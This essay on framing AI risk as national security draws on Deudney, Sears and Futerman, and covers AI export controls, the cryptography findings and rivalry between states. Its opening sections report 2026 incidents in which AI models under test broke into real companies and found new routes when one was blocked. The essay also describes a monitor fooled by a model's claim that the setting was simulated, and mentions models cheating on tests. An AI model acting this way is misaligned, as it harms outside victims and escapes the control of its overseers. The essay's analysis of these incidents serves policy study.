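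Under Deudney's test of type, these incidents are not national security threats, since he excluded accidents by name. They would probably also fail the broader test from Bergen and Garrett's group, because the damage was small. Accidents with more capable systems might pass it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concerns a similar incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, thought that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security".

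The source of the harm was much easier to identify than the source of climate change. One company and its testing partner were responsible, and they could change their methods immediately. The victims had no part in the tests, like people living downwind of a factory. But outsiders could see very little of what happened, whereas a factory's neighbours can see its smoke. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and later searched about 481 million records of many kinds. Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the company's own logs.

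Intention is the hardest of the tests to apply. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the break-ins, and they were not a contest of wills, which is how Wæver describes security. The models were trying to finish an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they did. But when one way of registering an account failed, Mythos 5 found another. In this respect it was more like a burglar than like pollution, and anyone who blocks one route has to expect such a system to try another.

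Deterrence needs an opponent with something to lose, so the comparison between an AI model and a burglar fails on that point. Information sometimes worked on a model where a threat would have been pointless, whereas few burglars would stop on learning that a house belonged to someone else. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

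Developers can also retrain the system, which nobody can do to an enemy. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always stated, correctly in this test, that the setting was simulated. Even if the improvement is real, 30% is far too high.

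Of the cases in the power plant example, the misfired missile is most like the attacks by Anthropic's models, because country B apologized and let inspectors in. Anthropic similarly notified the organizations its models had attacked and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The comparison is imperfect because a missile, unlike an AI model, can't choose its own route.

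An AI accident of this kind therefore calls for one set of methods for the system and another for the people involved. Engineers should treat the system under test much as they would an attacker, by isolating it, limiting its permissions and watching what it does. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thought that the old basics of cybersecurity still decided the outcome. Developers, victims and governments, however, mostly want the same thing, so keeping secrets from one another or making threats will usually hinder them.

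### What openness contributed

Deudney thought security organizations were unsuited to environmental work partly because they are secretive. The 2026 incidents give some direct evidence that secrecy would have made accidents harder to find and understand.

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, so one company's openness helped uncover accidents at another. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. Its staff found it in August while preparing records to share with METR, so outside scrutiny helped even before the outsiders had read everything. The explanation also changed between July and September. If Anthropic had only sent the government a secret report in July, officials might have told every company to check its network settings and paid little attention to how the models reasoned. Anthropic instead published the whole record of the Mythos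 5 run so that others could study it.

The UN panel recommends drawing on aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Pilots report near misses partly because another crew may be about to make the same mistake. AI companies are in much the same position, since several run similar tests on similar models. But a company has reason to keep quiet if it fears that a report could lead to a lawsuit or be used in a competitor's advertising, so governments may have to require reports.

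Some secrecy is reasonable even for accidents. The panel asks whether today's safeguards will still work once AI agents can understand and plan around them. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. If a developer publishes every detail of its monitors and tests, later models may learn those details in training. Developers may therefore have to share some tests only with other testers, but they can still tell the public what went wrong.

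The US government has been much more secretive than that. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

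Whether this secrecy is justified depends on why officials held each model back. If a model ignored instructions and broke out of its test environment, other companies need to know, because their next models may do the same. If it was unusually good at designing attacks, publishing the details could help someone carry one out.

### Misuse and restricted release

Someone who misuses AI intends harm and will try another method if the first fails. Secrecy can keep a useful tool from that person, and the threat of punishment may deter them. Deudney's point about intention therefore gives no reason to avoid security methods against misuse, and if anything supports using them.

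The test of type gives mixed results for AI misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected the targets to include hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. A foreign army that used AI to shut down a city's water supply would come close to organized violence, but a gang that used the same AI model to steal from pensioners would be committing a crime that the police could deal with.

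Misuse also differs from a missile attack in its source. The attackers may be anywhere, but the company that makes their tool is often in the same country as the victims, does not want the attack to succeed, and can refuse to supply the tool.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes the model as able to find and exploit software flaws by itself. Attackers can use that ability to break into systems, so giving defenders access first gives them a head start on finding and repairing the flaws.

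The head start is probably short. In June, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

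The US government has also asked for restrictions of this kind. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government directed Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, and asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before its public release on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would have its strongest abilities at first.

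Central control suits this job fairly well. Few companies can train such models, just as few made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so a government can reach most of them with a handful of requests. The weakness is that somebody has to decide whom to trust. A large bank will probably get early access, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may not, though attackers can target all three.

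Restricting access also did nothing to prevent Anthropic's accidents. The models were running in the company's own tests, and one of them was an internal research model. The tests were supposed to measure what the models could do without the cyber safeguards that released models have, so the models ran without them. The effort to prevent misuse thus created some of the conditions for the accidents. A government that worried only about attackers could tighten access to every powerful model and still have more accidents like these.

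### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone's messages at risk.

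Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more dangerous findings on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

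There is a strong case for keeping a method of breaking encryption secret, because anyone could use a published one against every system that still relied on the old mathematics. Attackers could also decrypt intercepted messages they had stored, even if the sender had since changed to a better cipher. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China might steal the work. An unpublished method could still be stolen, so only leaving it undiscovered would rule out theft.

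The NSA appears to have reasoned along these lines. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any significant finding first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

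The best-known opposing argument comes from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should carefully disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, because people need time to repair them, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, though her reasoning does not depend on it.

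Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement and agreed that slower research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had already paused their own research by then.

Which side is right depends partly on how likely theft is. Suppose replacing a weak cipher everywhere takes 24 months, and a hostile government would discover the weakness on its own in month 30.

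- If an American company finds the weakness now and warns people to switch, they finish in month 24, before the hostile government can do any damage.
- If the company pauses its research for a year and then finds the weakness, people finish switching in month 36, and the hostile government can read their messages for six months.
- If the company finds the weakness now but a spy steals the method in month 3, the hostile government can read messages for 21 months.

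With these invented numbers, continuing the research is better on average if the chance of theft is below 6 in 21, or about 29%. A company confident in its security would continue, but an intelligence agency that knows how often spies succeed might well stop.

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Reuters could not find out how widely the agency planned to apply its rules. After that warning, finding more ways to break the old ciphers would add little to the advice and would give spies more to steal. Research on the new ciphers is more useful, because it is much better to find a flaw before everyone has switched. On 30 November Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser judged that the results do not threaten systems in use today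 but deserve scientists' serious attention. A pause limited to the old ciphers is therefore much easier to defend than one that covers the whole field.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check results. Anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Subtler results, such as the one on AES, often need human experts to check that a proof addresses the right problem. A clearance requirement would leave fewer people able to do this. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed AI as a "public cryptanalysis capability" that had arrived at an ideal time, while the world was still choosing its new ciphers.

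Even where secrecy about the method is justified, the repair looks a lot like environmental work. A few companies can keep a method secret, but every bank, clinic and website has to replace its own cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NSA cannot order private clinics to update their servers, and Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that it aimed its detailed guidance mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors.

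People who have to act also need to know what is wrong. The NSA and two other agencies announced that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly. Officials could have reduced the confusion by naming the affected systems, but that would also have told attackers where to look.

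*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think the NSA's proposed controls on research would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) includes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. When someone intends to attack, a government has good reason to consider secrecy, but it can still keep the wrong things secret.

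### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both governments dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. If security language draws attention away from accidents, the institutes should have done less work on accidents since the renaming.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 |
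| Stated remit before | Dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, loss of control | The science of AI safety, with testing and guidance across a wide range of risks |
| Stated remit after | Risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; no focus on bias or free speech | Demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems; voluntary standards; opposing burdensome foreign rules |
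| Some later work on accidents | Tests of whether models can copy themselves, funding for alignment research, a public report of an accident in its own testing | Advice about models that cheat on tests |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. This describes misuse by an enemy and leaves out accidents.

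The institute nevertheless kept working on accidents. In April 2025 it published tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In July it launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026 it reported an accident of its own, as Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A body with "security" in its name had thus publicly reported its own mistake, showing the openness that Deudney thought security organizations lacked.

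The British government did drop bias when it changed the institute's name. Bias is often an AI accident too, since an algorithm that unfairly turns down loan applicants from one neighbourhood usually does so without anyone intending it. Of the different kinds of AI accident, bias is the least like an attack. It involves no attacker and builds up slowly across many small decisions, as pollution does, whereas a model that breaks into a company's computers acts much like a human attacker. But the institute has not narrowed its work completely. In December 2025 it published findings on people who turn to AI for emotional support, a subject with little connection to national security.

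The US government left "security" out of its institute's new name but narrowed the stated remit more than Britain did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the change, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's best-known early work under the new name was an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center still did some work on unwanted behaviour, and warned other testers about models that cheat, for example by looking up the answers online. The two cases suggest that a government's priorities matter more than its institute's name.

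VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models thoroughly. If so, the civilian institute now has a secondary role in the work the government created it to do. Companies reported their progress in cryptography to both bodies. The NSA is an obvious choice for code-breaking but a much worse one for accidents, because the next company to test a similar model needs to know what went wrong, and the NSA may not tell it.

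## AI rivalry between states

Deudney left pollution out of national security because it is not organized violence, but that reason does not exclude AI rivalry. The United States and China each fear that the other will use AI to gain a military advantage, and either might attack to prevent it. Intelligence agencies have a clear role here, and threats can work because each side is watching the other and has a lot to lose.

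But Deudney's warning about national feeling also applies to AI. A government hurrying to stay ahead of a rival may test its AI systems less carefully, and a bad enough accident would harm people in both countries. Officials can therefore be right to call AI a national security matter and still increase the danger by treating AI as a contest between states.

### Deudney on nuclear weapons

Deudney has spent decades on a similar problem. Nuclear weapons are plainly a matter of organized violence, so he has no objection to discussing them as a security issue, but he doesn't think a state can make itself safe by having more of them than its rivals. He proposed an alternative in *Whole Earth Security*, which Lester Brown's Worldwatch Institute published in 1983. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, develops the idea and sorts writers on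 nuclear weapons into three schools:

- Repairers treat nuclear weapons as one more military invention and want each state to find safety in its own strength.
- Reformers rely on deterrence, with arms control treaties to make it more stable.
- Revolutionaries think the weapons have made the old system of competing states too dangerous to keep, and want to eliminate them as far as possible.

Deudney is a revolutionary, but unlike many revolutionaries of the 1940s, he doesn't want a world government. He fears it could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, so he would have states restrain one another instead. Realists often compare states to billiard balls that knock together. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, and that it is more sensible to build an egg carton to protect them than to build a bigger ball.

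Under his plan, states would count the world's stock of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, then shrink it. They would dismantle their deployed weapons, but each could keep the means to rebuild some at heavily defended sites monitored by the others. A leader who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would have to wait while engineers assembled one, and more than one person would have to approve its use. States would also publish the results of weapons tests or carry them out jointly, and open their laboratories to one another, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950.

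No part of this plan is meant to give one country an advantage over another. Deudney's definition of security limits the kind of danger that counts, but it still allows for protection that rivals share, since two states can both become safer if both become weaker.

Deudney's account of nuclear war also includes environmental harm. Scientists concluded from research partly funded by the American military that soot from burning cities could cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. An attacker might starve its own people even if nobody fired back, which Deudney calls self-assured destruction.

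An AI race would resemble the nuclear arms race if a system that escaped control were as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rivals. AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, though. Deudney notes that all the world's weapons-usable nuclear material would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. An AI model is a file that a thief can copy. The data centres that train the largest models are much easier to find, so many proposals for verifying an AI agreement start there.

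### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears, who died in 2023 soon after finishing his doctorate, asked why states so seldom take extraordinary action when humanity is in danger. His dissertation sets out a theory of "macrosecuritization failure". According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, an online tribute, the great powers decide the outcome because no world government exists to act for everyone. The process runs roughly as follows:

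1. People with some authority, such as scientists, warn that a danger threatens all of humanity and call for extraordinary action.
2. Inside each great power, their warning competes with claims that a rival state threatens the nation.
3. If the warning about humanity prevails, the great powers may agree to act together.
4. If fear of the rival prevails, each government puts its own strength first and the danger remains.

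Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups on each side were, and what leaders believed about the threat. In the cases he studied, national claims usually won. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) draws a possible reason from Buzan and Wæver, which is that humanity, unlike a nation, can't define itself against a rival.

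He studied three cases in detail: the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the talks that produced the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In a longer list of ten cases, he counted the ozone layer, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. The failures included atomic energy, AI, biodiversity and the campaign to ban nuclear weapons.

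Atomic energy fits the theory best. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, from 1944, scientists and officials looked for a way to prevent an arms race while sharing the benefits of nuclear technology. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. But the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

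### Whether the framing causes the failure

A simpler explanation for Sears's pattern is that fear between rival states leads their officials to talk about national survival and also stops them from signing agreements. If so, changing the language would achieve little. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears, gives this some support. It reports that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Better arguments in Washington would not have changed Stalin's mind.

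One way to separate the two causes is to look for agreements between states that were still bitter rivals. Rivalry doesn't always prevent restraint. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and on the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles in 1972.

However, these agreements are not clear successes for the language of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States ended its programme partly because the programme might have helped adversaries get such weapons. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme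 in history.

Belfield suggests the limits on missile defence as a better example of cooperation between great powers. The example is awkward for Sears because both governments accepted the limits for reasons of national security, without having to put humanity first. Each wanted its own missiles to get through and feared that a race to build defences would be expensive and dangerous.

The end of the Cold War is stronger evidence for Sears. Deudney describes how Mikhail Gorbachev's government replaced the Marxist emphasis on class conflict with an emphasis on the interests of all humanity, and sought to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The language changed while the Soviet Union and the United States were still rivals, and large arms reductions followed. Deudney thinks these ideas helped bring about the reductions, though he notes that historians still argue about why the Cold War ended. The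 Soviet economy was also in serious trouble, which gave Gorbachev another reason to spend less on weapons.

Sears's explanation is also nearly circular, since great powers that agree a danger takes priority over everything else are already close to acting on it. The more informative part of his theory concerns how such agreement forms, but three detailed cases are too few to separate the effects of his three conditions. His AI case was also unfinished, as he died before governments held their first AI safety summit in November 2023.

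Other scholars give language a smaller role in explaining the failures. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) study nuclear weapons and climate change, and blame a political system built around states. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) focuses on timing. People disagree about how dangerous a new technology is, and by the time they agree, armies and industries depend on it and giving it up has become expensive.

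The same research explains why people can tolerate a terrible danger for a long time. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves four years has about a 96% chance of leaving office without one, and may have more urgent problems, but over fifty years the chance of war is about 39%. AI companies could reason the same way if each new model brought a large profit and only a small risk of disaster.

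### Who speaks for humanity

Even if warnings about threats to humanity change how states act, the change may not be for the better. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, ask who gets to decide what humanity needs. They fear that dominant states will present their own interests as everyone's, and that officials will apply the habits of national security, including secrecy and emergency powers, globally. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

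The Baruch Plan shows why this worry is reasonable. American officials offered it as protection for the whole world, but for some years it would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb. Sears recognized the problem, and Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

### Aschenbrenner and Futerman

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He thought AI systems might do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and could then improve themselves very quickly. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. He expected the US government to take over the work in a programme he called "the Project", and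 he wanted America far enough ahead to have some time to work on safety. He thought the US could offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

Gideon Futerman, who studies risks to human survival, replied that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of framing that Sears had found harmful. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". The word "existential" appeared seven times, but only one use clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China.

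These counts are rather weak evidence, because Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade American officials, who are used to thinking about national security. One of his three principles was also that "we must not screw it up". Futerman has better evidence. Aschenbrenner said his greatest fear was that China might steal an automated AI researcher just before the rapid improvement began. Someone who worried mainly about losing control of AI would probably have named a different fear.

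Futerman's other arguments don't depend on counting words:

- A country that gets ahead may never slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. People inside a race find it hard to tell that they have won.
- If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack before anyone finished building it.
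- Superintelligence might be so expensive that only a few governments could pay for it, and they would do so only if they thought national survival was at stake. If nobody persuaded them of this, a pause would be fairly cheap.

The point about expense is weaker now, because private companies raised the money without a government project. The danger of a pre-emptive attack is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because it follows from his own assumption that the American advantage would be decisive. A more decisive advantage would give China more reason to attack before the United States gains it.

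Aschenbrenner could answer that China will race no matter what Americans write. Futerman would reply that both governments are still deciding how to see the matter, and that essays like Aschenbrenner's influence them. He regarded that essay as an attempt to bring about the race it described.

### How beliefs can start a race

Suppose two rival countries are developing AI, and each can be careful or race. Each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100. If only one races, the other falls behind, unless the disaster happens. The table shows country A's expected loss, which depends on what its officials believe.

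| What A's officials believe | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind costs 5 | Being careful costs 0, racing costs 10 | Being careful costs 14.5, racing costs 20 |
| Falling behind costs 30 | Being careful costs 0, racing costs 10 | Being careful costs 37, racing costs 20 |
| Falling behind costs 30 and winning is worth 30 | Being careful costs 0, racing gains 17 | Being careful costs 37, racing costs 20 |

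If officials think falling behind would be a loss of only 5, country A should be careful whatever its rival does. If they think it would be a loss of 30, A should do whatever its rival does. Both countries would prefer to be careful together, and an agreement could last if each could check on the other. But if officials also think winning is worth 30, A should race whatever its rival does. A rival with the same beliefs will race too, so neither gets ahead and both face a 20% chance of disaster.

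In all three rows, the disaster is equally bad and racing is equally likely to lead to it. A writer who persuades both governments that victory is a great prize can therefore move them from a situation where an agreement would work to one where it would not. This is the strongest form of Futerman's complaint. But if the prize is real, keeping quiet about it will help only until the governments notice it themselves.

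### A national framing without a race to win

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to remove the advantage of building superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Aschenbrenner, they argue for seeing AI "through a national security lens", but they reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China could see the site by satellite, they write, and would not wait to find out whether the United States would dominate China or lose control of the system.

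"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that seems about to win the AI race. A government could begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, openly attack the computers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If everyone expects this, nobody can hope to win by racing. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper suggests that states build large data centres far from cities, agree on which projects are threatening, and allow inspections.

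Hendrycks and colleagues also list AI systems themselves as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists. They argue that a race makes officials accept far too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI, because losing to a rival seems worse.

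Their plan is more restrained than Aschenbrenner's, but it depends on governments recognizing a threatening project in time. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one running chatbots. Companies also already use AI to speed up their own research, so there may be no clear moment to act. A government that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary product, but if it waits too long, the other side may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

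They dismiss an international halt to AI development partly because nobody could verify it. But a government that can see its rival's projects clearly enough to know when to sabotage them can probably see enough to check a treaty. However, a government can act on a suspicion, whereas enforcing a treaty usually requires evidence that others will accept.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a more modest case for national framing. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon might require its companies to build in safeguards. It would be acting for its own citizens, but people everywhere would become safer. Similarly, if the US government made companies protect their models from Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects depend less on whether officials want to protect the nation or humanity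 than on how officials describe the threat and what they do about it.

This fits the history of arms control better than Sears's sharp contrast does. It also gives a way to judge national security policies on AI, by whether they give a rival a reason to respond. A plan to dominate the rival does, while safeguards against biological weapons don't, because they reduce a danger without threatening anyone.

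### Security language in government

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examined 25 American texts about AI, coding passages by theme. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its report. About 11% of the report's coded passages concerned military uses and 3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2% concerned military uses and 20% concerned regulation. In their statements, international groups of scientists mostly described a danger to humanity and asked for shared rules.

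A commission on national security was likely to write about rivals and armies anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the language changed anyone's mind. It does show that one government can describe AI in very different ways at the same time. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian document from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, treats rivalry itself as a danger, listing war caused by competition between AI superpowers among the threats to national security.

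Governments may also mean different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which words appeared within about 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. "Safety" was most closely tied to "health" in the European texts and to "robustness" in the American ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability".

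Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe, the United States and China are regulating different things. European officials want to certify a product, American officials want a system that performs well, and Chinese officials want to protect social order. On this view, negotiators could all sign a statement in favour of "safe AI" and still disagree about what they had promised.

The warning is useful, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The European texts include a long product safety law and the American ones an executive order, so some of the differences come from the type of document. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the American results partly describe a policy that no longer exists. Officials who disagree about censorship or product rules can still run the same test for whether a model helps people make a virus.

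The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more worried about safety standards. In 2025 the institute's Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that talk of an AI arms race had led companies and some AI safety groups to accept weaker standards for military systems. Engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft controls have to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. Nobody can yet show this for large language models, which sometimes make things up, but armed forces are adopting them for fear of falling behind. Khlaaf and West think this makes the United States less secure.

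Khlaaf and West's argument supports Deudney's concern about urgency and shows how it applies in practice. A commander might reasonably accept an unreliable tool if an enemy were about to attack, but a rivalry can last for decades, and people can use it to excuse poor testing throughout. Khlaaf and West also argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from ordinary safety engineering. That criticism is less convincing, because someone who fears extinction has good reason to want stricter tests.

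### Proposals to slow down

AI companies face the same problem as states. A company that pauses to test its models may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would matter most when each side would slow down if it could be sure the other would too, as in the middle row of the table.

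In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. In November he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had supported the September call. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would benefit from rules they had helped to write.

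Sacks's objection deserves attention, since large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones can. A law would solve the companies' problem with one another by making them all wait at the same time, but it would not bind China. If Chinese developers were only three months behind, a 90-day wait that they did not match could use up the whole American lead. People who think the lead protects the world will therefore see Amodei's plan as dangerous, while those who worry more about AI improving faster than people can check it will see the wait as a good use of the lead, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner said leads were for.

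On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, and it exempts technology that is already public.

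Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's reasoning suggests that such controls could protect other countries even if China wants them mainly for its own advantage. This draft would probably do little against misuse, because criminals can download published models or use restricted ones online. Like American limits on selling advanced chips to China, it seems better suited to keeping valuable knowledge from foreign competitors.

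### What rivals can still agree on

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a small step, but it dealt directly with organized violence, and neither country gave up anything it wanted. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and a few days later China proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI.

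In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June 2026 of an agreement to control AI as the superpowers had once controlled nuclear arms. He described two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China, in which money and physical limits were the only real constraints.

Rival states can cooperate without a broad treaty. Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked in 2025 which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share without revealing secrets or helping each other build dangerous systems. They thought the best candidates were methods for verifying what an AI developer is doing and common procedures for safety work. Research that requires access to a company's strongest models would be much riskier to share.

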